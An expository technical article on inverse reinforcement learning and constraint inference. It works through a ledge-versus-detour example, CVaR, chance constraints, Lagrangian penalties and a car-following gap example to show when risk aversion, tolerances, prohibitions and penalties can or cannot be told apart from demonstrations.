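# Telling risk-averse demonstrators apart from constraint-following ones

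## What could explain a demonstrator who avoids danger?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers objectives from behaviour. An engineer records a person or an agent, called the demonstrator (or "expert" in many papers), doing a task such as driving a car or walking round an obstacle. An algorithm then searches for the objective that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. Constraint inference, a newer, related field, searches for the limits a demonstrator obeys, usually assuming that the objective is already known.

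Both fields have difficulty when the demonstrator avoids danger. A hiker who always goes round a cliff, for example, may dislike risk itself, may accept cliff paths only if the chance of a fall is below some limit, or may follow a rule against all cliff paths. She may also have no special attitude to risk and no rule, but think a fall would be much worse than an onlooker supposes.

A small example makes the difficulty exact. Two routes lead to the same place. The ledge costs nothing to walk but ends, with probability p, in a fall of cost L. The detour costs d for certain. Let p = 0.05, L = 100 and d = 10. The expected cost of the ledge is 0.05 × 100 = 5, half the price of the detour, and yet the demonstrator, who knows these odds, takes the detour every time. (The ledge is an invented illustration, and the sums on it are the author's own arithmetic, not results from a paper.)

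### Decision processes, policies and demonstrations

The usual setting for both fields is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, and a reward R(s, a). Most versions add a discount factor γ, which shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped. In the ledge example, the states are the fork, the ledge, the detour, the fall and the destination, and only the step from the ledge to the next state is random.

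A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent following π produces a trajectory, the sequence of states it visits and actions it takes. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory. Because transitions are random, one policy can produce many trajectories, so its total cost, Z, is random. Z is 100 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise for the ledge, and always 10 for the detour.

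Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the inverse problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on control. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought it to MDPs, where the task is to take a policy, or trajectories from it, and find a reward function for which that policy is optimal. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell had two uses in mind. One was to model how humans and animals learn, and the other was to obtain a reward for training an artificial agent, since a reward is often a far more compact description of behaviour than the policy.

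Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so "explains" any demonstrator. More data of the same sort does not help, because two rewards that lead to the same policy also lead to the same distribution of trajectories. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) formalizes this failure of identifiability, in which no estimator that uses only those trajectories can tell the two rewards apart.

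Most IRL methods narrow the set by making assumptions, and an important one here is that people are risk-neutral. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, observe that the standard methods assume this by treating people as minimising expected cost. A risk-neutral walker with the costs above would be on the ledge.

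Constraint inference takes the objective as known and infers the constraints. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes it as the complement of IRL, which infers the objective given the constraints. If a near-optimal demonstrator passed up an available trajectory that would have done better on the known objective, something must have ruled it out. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem ill-posed, because quite different forbidden regions can explain the same path.

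### Four candidate motives

Each account of the detour amounts to an optimisation problem that the demonstrator might be solving.

| Explanation | What the demonstrator does | What the learner has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Risk attitude | minimises ρ(Z), where ρ is a risk measure | ρ |
| Chance constraint | maximises expected reward subject to P(harm) ≤ ψ | the tolerance ψ |
| Prohibition | maximises expected reward without ever using a pair (s, a) in a barred set C | C |
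| Larger penalty | minimises expected cost, with a fall priced at L′ > L | L′ |

In the rows for the chance constraint and the prohibition, the expected reward already includes the stated penalty of 100 for a fall, and the limit applies in addition to it.

A risk measure is a rule that turns an uncertain cost into one number, which the demonstrator uses to compare options.

A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad event. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) applies the cap to each step. For every dangerous state x, the demonstrator may only take actions whose probability of leading straight to x is at most ψ(x). Setting ψ(x) = 1 removes the constraint, and setting ψ(x) = 0 prohibits any action that could lead straight to x. A cap per step and a cap per journey are equivalent on the ledge, which has only one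 risky step, but not on longer routes. If a route has ten steps that each carry a 0.01 chance of a fall, every step satisfies a per-step cap of 0.01, but the walker falls on about 9.6% of journeys.

A closely related constraint is the expected-cost budget, which much of the reinforcement learning literature calls a soft constraint. It limits the expected discounted cost, E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε, where c is a cost the designer keeps separate from the reward. Liu and colleagues point out that such a budget lets some trajectories exceed ε if others stay far enough below it; it becomes a hard constraint only when ε equals the lowest cost any trajectory can achieve. If c is 1 for a fall and 0 for everything else, a fall ends the journey, and there is no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of a fall, so the budget is a chance constraint.

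Scobee and Sastry define prohibitions as a set C of barred state-action pairs, and distinguish constraints on states, on actions and on features, which are measurable properties of what the agent is doing, such as its distance from an edge. In their example, a general car model allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road might never exceed 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never exceed 4 m/s² because its engine can't. The formalism treats both limits the same way, and trajectories alone don't show whether a demonstrator was forbidden to do something or unable to do it.

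Another possible explanation is that the demonstrator assigns a larger penalty to danger. This explanation is always available because it only requires changing a number. For example, a risk-neutral walker who privately assigns a penalty of 300 to a fall has an expected penalty of 15 on the ledge and goes round. It is also hard to rule out mathematically. Liu and colleagues write the problem with an expected-cost budget in its dual form, where the constraint becomes a penalty of λ per unit of cost, subtracted from the reward. Within a single environment, and with λ set correctly, a demonstrator who obeys a budget and one who applies this penalty can end up with the same policy.

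Chou and colleagues object to modeling a constraint as a penalty. An autonomous car absolutely must avoid collisions, they argue, and penalizing collisions is a different requirement because the agent will still accept the penalty if the gain is large enough. They also argue that modeling a constraint as a penalty makes it unclear whether the demonstrator made a given movement to escape the penalty or to do better on the real objective, so what the learner infers transfers poorly to tasks with other objectives. They address this by assuming the objective is known. That is reasonable for a robot arm with a quadratic cost on effort, but it is a much stronger assumption for a person near a cliff, where how bad a fall would be is itself uncertain.

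### Value at risk, conditional value at risk and coherence

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) explains risk measures using a hypothetical agency that certifies robots and makes each owner deposit enough money beforehand to cover the damage. The deposit for an uncertain cost Z is ρ(Z). On the ledge, a risk-neutral agency asks for the expected cost, 5, while an agency that plans for the worst case asks for 100. Most attitudes worth modelling lie between these two.

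Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the cost exceeds with probability at most α:

VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

At α = 0.10 the ledge has a VaR of 0, since the chance of any loss is only 0.05. As α drops below 0.05, the VaR jumps straight to 100, so it is 100 at α = 0.01. VaR also links risk measures to chance constraints. Majumdar and Pavone note that requiring VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0 is the same as requiring P(Z > 0) ≤ α.

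VaR ignores how bad the worst cases are. In one of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a controller incurs costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A second controller incurs costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second controller, despite its 20% chance of a ten-billion cost. They conclude that chance constraints suit yes-or-no harms, such as hitting an obstacle, but are poorly suited to harms that vary in severity.

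Conditional value at risk (CVaR) repairs this. At level α it is the mean cost over the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du.

At α = 0.10, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst ten of a hundred walks along the ledge. Those ten consist of five falls and five safe crossings, so the CVaR is (5 × 100 + 5 × 0)/10 = 50. A smaller α means more aversion to risk. At α = 1, the CVaR is the average cost of all the walks, which is the expected cost of 5.

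The half-and-half composition of that worst tenth deserves a warning. Singh and colleagues define CVaR, for continuous distributions, as the mean of the costs at or above the VaR. Apply that formula to the ledge at α = 0.10 and it gives 5, because the VaR is 0 and every walk costs at least 0. A strongly risk-averse walker would come out looking risk-neutral. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, warned about exactly such distributions (expected shortfall is a close cousin of CVaR, and in its careful form the same thing): when losses come in lumps, definitions that otherwise agree can differ, and some lose their good properties. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* works out the theory for lumpy losses as well. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, has a worked case with losses of 0, 10 and 50 at probabilities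 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, where the naive average over the tail is 20 and the exact CVaR is 30. (Oliveira labels the level by confidence, so 0.90 there is α = 0.10 here. Both habits are common.)

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a reasonable risk measure in finance should have, and calls any measure with all four "coherent". The numbers below use CVaR on the ledge, at α = 0.10 unless stated otherwise.

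- *Monotonicity*: if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). An option that never costs more cannot be riskier. When the price of a fall rises from 100 to 120, the CVaR goes up from 50 to 60.
- *Translation invariance*: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c for any fixed amount c. A toll of 3 at the start of the ledge takes the CVaR to 53.
- *Positive homogeneity*: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the risk, here to 100, just as a change of currency would.
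- *Subadditivity*: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two gambles together are no riskier than the sum of the two apart. At α = 0.05 one ledge has a CVaR of 100, and two independent ledges, with a separate walker on each, have a joint CVaR of 105, well under 200.

VaR fails subadditivity, as the same pair of ledges shows. At α = 0.05 each ledge has a VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one walker falls is 0.0975, so the VaR of the pair is 100. Another popular rule, the mean plus a multiple of the variance, breaks monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely, with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first list is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, while the second's is 3.4375, so the rule ranks the second as better. The expected cost and the worst case both pass all four tests, so risk neutrality belongs to the coherent family.

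Methods for inferring coherent measures use a second description of them. On a finite set of outcomes, ρ is coherent exactly when ρ(Z) is the largest expected cost over some fixed, compact and convex set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope. For CVaR at α = 0.10, the envelope contains every distribution that makes each outcome at most ten times as likely as originally stated. The worst of these for the walker raises the chance of a fall from 0.05 to 0.5, which gives an expected cost of 50, as before. Singh and colleagues conclude that risk aversion and distrust of the stated odds fit into one model, because a demonstrator with a coherent risk measure acts like someone who is unsure of the probabilities and plans for the worst of the plausible ones.

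### Two kinds of prohibition

At the fork, a rule could forbid either a place or an outcome. If it forbids being on the ledge, C contains every state-action pair whose state is the ledge. If it forbids any action that could end in a fall, C contains every pair (s, a) from which a fall has positive probability. This second rule is the chance constraint with ψ = 0.

At p = 0.05, both rules require the walker to take the detour. If a railing makes a fall impossible, only the rule against the ledge still requires it. Without the railing, the rule against falls can leave the walker no permitted option, because it bars both routes if the detour also carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fall. Majumdar and Pavone similarly remark, about planning for the worst case, that a car whose goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. McPherson and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum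 tolerance that keeps at least one action open in every state from which the dangerous state is reachable.

Scobee and Sastry observe that in a deterministic MDP an agent knows where each action leads, so barring a state amounts to barring every action that leads into it, then every action that leads into a state with no permitted actions left, and so on back. They concede that with random transitions the meaning of barring a state is less obvious and depends on the system. In their appendix, they make the surprising assumption that whoever selected the demonstrations left out the runs that ended in a barred state, and they rescale the probabilities to match. If the fall from the ledge is the barred state, walkers still use the ledge, but the 5% who fall are missing from the data, so the ledge looks perfectly safe. A walker who chose it half the time would appear to choose it about 48.7%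 of the time. This is a sensible account of how data sets get made, but a ban on falls in this sense gives nobody a reason to take the detour. Walkers have that reason only under the strict version, which rules out any action that might lead to a fall.

### What the detour leaves open

The demonstrator accepts a certain cost of 10 to avoid a gamble with an expected cost of 5. A CVaR level of 0.10, a tolerance of 0.01, either prohibition, or a private cost of 300 for a fall would each produce that choice. The choice alone therefore doesn't show which of them is the reason, and a learner would need other evidence to tell them apart. McPherson and colleagues, who modelled their demonstrator with chance constraints, end by asking whether a risk-sensitive measure would describe human experts better.

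The demonstrator's reason for the detour matters because a trained agent will meet forks that the demonstrator never did, though it makes no difference to someone who only wants to reproduce the detour at this fork. Liu and colleagues give a simple case in which a short path earns 10, a longer one earns 9, and the demonstrator takes the longer one. A learner can conclude that the short path is barred, or that it carries a hidden penalty of more than 1, say 2. Now suppose the longer path earns only 7. The agent that learned a bar still takes the longer path, while the agent that learned a penalty takes the short one, which is worth 10 − 2 = 8 to it. If the demonstrator was obeying a rule, the agent that learned a penalty breaks it. If the demonstrator was only weighing a penalty against the reward, the agent that learned a bar gives up a point of reward for no reason.

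## When do the explanations predict the same behaviour?

With the two paths worth 10 and 9, a learned ban and a learned penalty led to the same behaviour until the rewards changed. Sometimes two explanations agree like this only because of the particular numbers at one fork. In other cases they are the same optimisation problem written in two ways, and no amount of demonstrations from that environment will separate them.

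### How much one detour leaves open

With the same numbers as before (d = 10, L = 100 and p = 0.05), each explanation turns the walker's choice of the detour into an inequality. (The sums on the ledge are again the author's own arithmetic.)

| Explanation | She goes round when | On the ledge | Value for later examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | pL/α > d, for α ≥ p | α < 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
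| Penalty of k times L | kpL > d | k > 2 | k = 5, so a fall costs 500 |
| Chance constraint | p > ψ | ψ < 0.05 | ψ = 0.02 |
| Prohibition | a rule forbids the ledge, or any chance of a fall | always | none needed |

For α below 0.05, the CVaR of the ledge is 100, which also exceeds 10, so the range for α extends down towards zero. At α = 0.49 the walker averages over almost half of all outcomes and is only mildly cautious, while at α = 0.01 she considers only falls. A thousand more detours at the same fork would not narrow these ranges, because each detour gives the same inequality.

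Allowing for mistakes hardly helps to tell the explanations apart. McPherson and colleagues assume a demonstrator who picks among the permitted actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the expected reward. If a walker errs in this way and gives a fall a penalty of 500, her expected reward is −25 on the ledge and −10 otherwise, so she takes the ledge on about three journeys in ten million. Under a prohibition she never takes it, but no realistic data set would show the difference.

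The range for ψ assumes that the tolerance applies to each action separately, as in McPherson and colleagues' version, so the walker can't meet it by randomising between routes. If it applied to her policy as a whole, then with ψ = 0.02 she could take the ledge on 40% of her journeys and fall on 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of them. Her average cost would be 8, compared with 10 for the detour alone, so an optimal walker would not take the detour every time. The ψ in the table is the per-action tolerance. The policy-wide tolerance is the expected-cost budget, whose connection to penalties is discussed below.

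### CVaR and a multiplied penalty

A walker with α = 0.2 and one with k = 5 both treat the ledge as a penalty of 25, and their behaviour matches well beyond this fork.

For a single harm of size L with probability p ≤ α, the VaR_u that CVaR averages equals L while u is below p and 0 from there on. The area under that step is Lp, and dividing by α gives

CVaR_α(Z) = L·p/α.

A risk-neutral walker who assigns the harm a loss of L/α gets the same number. If a route also has a sure loss c, CVaR rises by c because it is translation invariant, and the risk-neutral walker's expected loss also rises by c. As long as no route's probability of harm exceeds α, the two walkers therefore rank every pair of such routes the same way, and adding forks with higher cliffs or longer detours won't distinguish them.

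The argument also holds when harms differ in size. If the harms on a route have a combined probability of at most α, the worst fraction α of cases includes all of them, and the other cases in that fraction involve no harm. The CVaR is then the expected harm divided by α. So a demonstrator with α = 0.2 who faces a mixture of bruises, broken legs and deaths, with a combined probability of at most 0.2, acts like someone who multiplies the severity of each harm by five.

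A risk-neutral walker who assigns a fall a penalty of 100 but believes the ledge gives way one time in four would also arrive at the same 25. Her belief is the worst distribution in the risk envelope at α = 0.2. It is also plausible, since Singh and colleagues assume an expert who knows which disturbances can occur but not how probable they are. Choices of this kind let a learner recover only the product of the weight on a fall and its penalty.

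The tie depends on two conditions. First, the multiplier must apply to the harm but not to the sure costs. A walker who multiplies everything by five compares 25 with 50 and takes the ledge, as a risk-neutral person would. Second, the probability of harm over the whole route must not exceed α. If a path has five such ledges in a row and a fall ends the journey, the chance of falling is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%, which exceeds α = 0.2. CVaR is then 100, because it can't exceed the worst cost, while the expected cost with the fivefold penalty is about 113. Even then, the predictions differ only if the detour's cost is between those two figures.

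### Tolerances, quantiles and tail averages

A chance constraint and a limit on VaR are the same requirement. For any threshold z,

P(Z > z) ≤ ψ exactly when VaR_ψ(Z) ≤ z.

The equivalence follows from the definition of the VaR as the smallest threshold that satisfies the chance constraint. Every lower threshold fails the constraint by definition, and every higher one satisfies it because raising the threshold can't increase the probability of exceeding it. Majumdar and Pavone's version is the case z = 0. Capping a probability and capping a quantile are therefore two ways of writing the same constraint. This holds for every distribution of costs, so changing the environment can't distinguish a demonstrator who does one from a demonstrator who does the other.

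A demonstrator who minimises VaR differs from one who caps a probability, but the two are hard to tell apart at the ledge. At level 0.02, the VaR of the ledge is 100 when p exceeds 0.02 and 0 otherwise, while the detour costs 10 either way. The VaR-minimiser therefore takes the detour for exactly the same values of p as a walker with a tolerance of 0.02. Their choices can differ if the detour costs much less. If it cost 1 and p were 0.015, the walker with a tolerance would be allowed to use the ledge but would prefer the detour, because the ledge has an expected cost of 1.5. The VaR-minimiser would take the ledge, because its VaR would be 0.

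A limit on CVaR is stricter than the matching chance constraint. VaR_u never increases as u grows, so its average over all u up to ψ is at least VaR_ψ. If CVaR_ψ(Z) ≤ z, then VaR_ψ(Z) ≤ z, and so P(Z > z) ≤ ψ. Anyone who keeps her CVaR under a limit also satisfies the matching chance constraint, so an observer can never rule out that constraint from her behaviour.

However, a route can satisfy the chance constraint and still break the CVaR limit. Suppose a firmer ledge has a fall probability of p = 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.02. The route satisfies the chance constraint at any threshold, no matter how severe the fall. If a fall has a cost of 100, the route's CVaR at level 0.02 is 0.01 × 100/0.02 = 50, which would exceed a limit of 10. If the cost were 10,000, the CVaR would be 5,000. A demonstrator following the CVaR limit therefore rejects some routes that the chance constraint allows,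 depending on how severe a fall would be.

Tolerances also inherit VaR's failure of subadditivity, so two hazards can each pass when the pair fails. Suppose a route has two independent hazards, each with a 4% chance of a harm of 100, and the hiker tolerates 5%. Each hazard alone has a VaR of 0 at level 0.05 and passes. Together they cause at least one harm with probability 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the VaR of the total is 100 and the pair fails. A hiker who crosses both in a day may tolerate 4% per crossing or 8% per day. Her record fits both, so the learner has to choose the unit before it can assign her tolerance a value.

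### Tolerances and lists of barred actions

For each state and action, McPherson and colleagues define an indicator Φ, which is 1 if the action respects every tolerance and 0 if it breaks one. Once the transition probabilities are fixed, the zeros of Φ form a list of barred state-action pairs. A policy respects the tolerances exactly when it never uses a pair on the list. In their model, the demonstrator's choices depend on the tolerances only through Φ, so the tolerances and the list give every possible data set the same likelihood.

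Prohibition methods also search for a list of this kind. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Scobee and Sastry's maximum likelihood constraint inference as starting from an empty set and repeatedly adding the state-action pairs that most raise the likelihood of the demonstrations. Any trajectory that contains a listed pair has probability zero. The list does not record whether a pair is there because a rule forbids it or because it carries a 3% chance of disaster and the demonstrator tolerates at most 2%.

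In McPherson and colleagues' test environment, an agent that accepts a 2% risk of entering a dangerous cell would behave identically to one that accepts an 80% risk. The simulated agent moves on a grid in eight directions, and with probability 0.1 it slips at random into one of the other seven directions. Away from the edges of the grid, a step aimed at a dangerous cell therefore reaches it with probability 0.9, and a step aimed elsewhere reaches it with probability 0.1/7, or about 0.014. The tolerance for dangerous cells is 0.25, but any value from about 0.0143 to just under 0.9 would bar the same actions, the steps aimed at a dangerous cell. (This range is the author's calculation from their set-up.)

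Every set of per-step tolerances produces a list, but some lists match no set of tolerances. If two state-action pairs lead to the same places with the same probabilities, a tolerance must allow both or neither, while a rule-maker can forbid only one. Even when a list and a set of tolerances match, they do so only as long as the probabilities stay the same. For example, adding a railing to the ledge changes Φ but doesn't change an existing list.

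### Budgets and prices

The dual, or Lagrangian, form of an expected-cost budget replaces the limit ε on a policy's average cost J_C(π) with a penalty weighted by a multiplier λ. The agent then maximises J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − ε), where J(π) is the expected reward. For the right multiplier, written λ\*, every policy that is optimal under the budget also maximises this penalised objective.

To see why, we can plot each policy as a point, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. Liu and colleagues note that the cost constraint is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Expected reward is also linear in it, so mixtures of two policies fill in the straight line between their points, and the whole region is convex. The best policy within the budget lies on the upper edge of that region, where a line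 of slope λ\* touches the region without cutting into it. No policy lies above that line, so none has a higher expected reward minus λ\* times expected cost than the policy that is optimal under the budget.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove the same inclusion for a version with minimum requirements and long-run averages. Strong duality, which they take from earlier work, makes the best value under the constraints equal to the best value of the Lagrangian problem at λ\*. The optimal constrained policy achieves that value in the Lagrangian problem, so it must be one of that problem's optima. They stress that the Lagrangian problem can also have other optima, some of which break the constraints.

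The ledge example has such optima. Suppose the constraint allows falls on at most 2% of journeys (ε = 0.02). The best policy then takes the ledge on 40% of journeys, at an average cost of 8. The penalty per fall that makes this policy optimal solves 5 + 0.05λ = 10, which gives λ\* = 100. But with that penalty both routes have an expected cost of 10, so every policy is optimal, including one that always takes the ledge and falls on 5% of journeys. Always taking the ledge is the only optimum under any lower penalty, and always going round is the only optimum under any higher one, so no penalty makes the 40% mixture the only optimum.

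The same thing happens beyond the ledge example. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that a decision process without constraints always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while constrained problems often need randomisation. When they do, the version that replaces the constraints with weights in the reward must have several optimal policies. Their example is a monitoring robot with a base and two regions to watch. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it may stay or go back. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing each available move with probability one half. Suppose the two requirements are replaced by weights λ₁ and λ₂ on time in the regions, where time at the base has weight 1. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base,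 which leaves too little for the regions. If one weight is the larger and exceeds 1, the robot stays in that region for good. If both equal 1, every policy is equally good. This is bad for an inverse learner, because the only weights that fit the demonstrator would fit any other demonstrator just as well.

The price also belongs to the environment and not to the demonstrator. On the ledge, whenever the budget binds, it is

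λ\* = (d − pL)/p.

A detour costing 20 raises the price λ from 100 to 300. Lowering the fall probability to 0.025 with the original detour also raises λ. At a fall probability of 0.01, even constant use of the ledge stays within the budget, so λ drops to 0. Suppose a learner infers λ = 100 at the original fork and uses it at the fork where the detour costs 20. The ledge then costs 10, so the agent always takes it and falls on 5% of journeys, against a budget of 2%. A demonstrator with the budget would still use the ledge on 40% of journeys. Jang, Song and Park (2023) avoid the mistake of reusing λ in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, where a robot arm carries a tray without tilting its load too far. They learn a cost function and a limit from demonstrations, carry those over to the new task, and solve for λ again.

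Recent papers still describe the Lagrangian form as equivalent to the constrained problem, but whether it is depends on how λ is chosen. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises over policies while λ takes its worst value for each policy. This problem is equivalent, because λ can grow without bound for any policy over budget and drive the objective to minus infinity. A fixed λ can't do this, and a learner that explains a demonstrator by a penalty recovers a fixed λ. Increasing it doesn't restore the equivalence in general. Jang and colleagues write that the result converges to the constrained solution as λ increases, which holds when the budget equals the lowest achievable cost. With a budget of 0.02 on the ledge, every λ above 100 makes the walker go round every time, at a cost of 10, when the budget allows a cost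 of 8.

Within one environment, a large enough finite penalty can produce the same behaviour as an outright ban. *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints* (2019) shows, under its assumptions, that any feasible problem with constraints that must hold at every step is equivalent to an unconstrained problem with bounded rewards. On the ledge, any λ above 100 is enough, which puts the total penalty for a fall above 200, the same boundary as k > 2 in the table. However, the required penalty is d/p, which grows as a fall becomes less likely. At p = 0.001, the penalty must exceed 10,000 before the walker goes round. No single finite penalty can therefore reproduce a ban on any chance of falling in every environment.

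### Planning for the worst

The most extreme coherent risk measure has a risk envelope that contains every probability distribution over the outcomes. The worst of these distributions puts all its weight on the costliest outcome, so ρ(Z) is the largest possible cost. A walker who uses this measure assigns the ledge a cost of 100 whenever p is above zero, and she takes any detour that costs less. She behaves the same way at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.000001, and her behaviour matches that of someone forbidden to take any action that could end in a fall.

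A less risk-averse walker can behave the same way as a worst-case planner. CVaR at any level α ≤ p also equals 100 on the ledge, so a demonstrator with α = 0.02 is indistinguishable from a worst-case planner wherever every danger has a probability of at least 2%.

The risk-averse demonstrator stops behaving like a rule-follower once the alternative is worse than the harm. If the only detour means a loss of 150, she takes the ledge, because the most she can lose there is 100, whereas a person following a prohibition still takes the detour. For harms such as death, where L is enormous, demonstrations will rarely include a detour bad enough to reveal the difference, and an experimenter can hardly arrange one.

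The two also differ when the detour carries a tiny risk. If it has a one-in-a-million chance of the same fall, its worst case is 10 + 100 = 110, compared with 100 for the ledge. The worst-case planner therefore takes the ledge, perversely accepting a 5% chance of falling to save 10. The strict ban on falls again permits neither route.

### Environments without chance

Many demonstrations come from environments where each action has a single, certain result, so risk attitude has no effect on the behaviour they record. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove this in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* for a demonstrator who maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is a strictly increasing utility function that encodes her attitude to risk. They show that if the dynamics are deterministic, the policies optimal under U are exactly those optimal for a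 risk-neutral agent (Proposition 3.2). This is because, without chance, the demonstrator can choose her trajectory, and she picks the one with the highest U. Since U is strictly increasing, that trajectory also has the highest total reward.

The same holds for coherent risk measures. Positive homogeneity gives ρ(0) = 0, and translation invariance then gives ρ(c) = c for any sure cost c, so every coherent measure ranks sure costs in the same way. Because all transition probabilities are 0 or 1, every tolerance ψ below 1 bars the same actions, namely those that lead to the dangerous state. Of the four motives for a detour, only the larger penalty and the prohibition remain distinct, and data from such an environment carry no information about α or the size of the tolerance.

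This affects a fair share of the literature on constraints, since five of the eighteen methods that Liu and colleagues summarise, including Scobee and Sastry's, are for deterministic environments. However, Proposition 3.2 depends on whether the environment was deterministic for the demonstrator. If a learner models the ledge as a safe path of cost 0 because nobody fell in the recordings, a risk-averse walker who avoids it seems to incur an unnecessary cost of 10 on each journey. Because the model excludes risk attitude, the learner can explain this only by a penalty or a ban that the walker never had in mind.

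Random transitions are necessary for learning a risk attitude, but one random environment is rarely enough. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with two actions. One pays 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal chances, the other pays 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chances, and the demonstrator chooses the wider gamble. With U(0) = 0, any utility for which U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75) explains this choice. Two such utilities both assign 0.01 to a payment of 0.25 and 1.99 to a payment of 1, but the first assigns 0.02 to a payment of 0.75 and the second assigns 0.99. If the other action is changed to pay 1 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, it is worth 0.597 under both utilities. The wider gamble is worth 0.505 under the first utility and 0.7475 under the second, so a demonstrator with the first would switch actions and a demonstrator with the second would not.

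## How is a coherent risk measure inferred from demonstrations?

A choice in a single gamble, like the one in Lazzati and Metelli's example, is consistent with many risk attitudes, so a learner needs to combine evidence from many choices. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) proposed a method that searches the whole family of coherent risk measures, from risk neutrality to planning for the worst, instead of starting from a formula such as CVaR. Singh and colleagues later extended it to people who plan several moves ahead. The search is manageable because the learner only has to find the demonstrator's risk envelope, and demonstrations can rule distributions out of it.

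### One driver, one gap

A driver follows another car and chooses a gap u. If the leader cruises, the gap costs her (u − 1)², and if it brakes, (u − 5)². The best gap is therefore 1 behind a leader that is sure to cruise and 5 behind one that is sure to brake. The leader really brakes with probability 0.1. (The example and all the sums on it are the author's own.)

If the driver puts the probability of braking at q, her expected cost is

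(1 − q)(u − 1)² + q(u − 5)²,

which is smallest at u = 1 + 4q. A risk-neutral driver who knows the odds keeps a gap of 1.4.

With two outcomes, one number q describes a distribution, and a risk envelope is an interval of values of q. The driver judges each gap by the q in her interval that gives the highest expected cost. At any gap below 3, braking costs more than cruising, so the worst q is the top of the interval, b. She keeps a gap of 1 + 4b as long as b is at most 0.5. If 0.5 lies inside the interval, she keeps a gap of 3, where both outcomes cost 4, so the odds don't affect her expected cost.

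Now suppose a learner who knows her costs sees her at 2.6. Three steps turn this into a statement about her envelope.

1. Some distribution in the envelope must make 2.6 the best gap. The slope of the expected cost at 2.6 is 3.2 − 8q, which is zero only at q = 0.4.
2. At q = 0.4, a gap of 2.6 has an expected cost of 0.6 × 2.56 + 0.4 × 5.76 = 3.84.
3. Her risk measure takes the highest expected cost in the envelope, so no distribution in it can make 2.6 cost more than 3.84. The expected cost there is 2.56 + 3.2q, so every q in the envelope is at most 0.4.

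Singh and colleagues do the same with any finite number of outcomes, which they call disturbances, and any number of controls. They take the envelope to be a polytope, a set with flat faces and finitely many corners. For an observed state x\* and control u\*, let g(x\*, u\*) be the list of costs, one for each disturbance. When no control is at its limit, the learner solves

maximise g(x\*, u\*)ᵀv over all probability vectors v, subject to ∇ᵤ g(x\*, u\*)ᵀv = 0.

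The constraint comes from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which generalise the rule that the slope is zero at a minimum. With many disturbances, many vectors v can make the slope zero, and the action doesn't determine which one produced it. The program therefore picks the one with the highest expected cost, τ′, which is at least as high as the risk the demonstrator assigned to her own action. Every distribution in her envelope then satisfies g(x\*, u\*)ᵀv ≤ τ′, which describes a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat cut. Probabilities enter both the expected cost and its slope linearly, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In their first experiment, Majumdar and colleagues needed about a tenth of a second for each two seconds of driving.

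The method needs a small change when a control is at its limit. A driver with the brake pedal on the floor may still want to brake harder, so the slope need not be zero, and the program includes extra variables to account for this. Suppose the traffic behind had kept our driver from leaving a gap of more than 2.6. Any q of at least 0.4 would then explain her gap, so the program would return q = 1 and the cut would exclude nothing.

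### Other drivers who would keep 2.6

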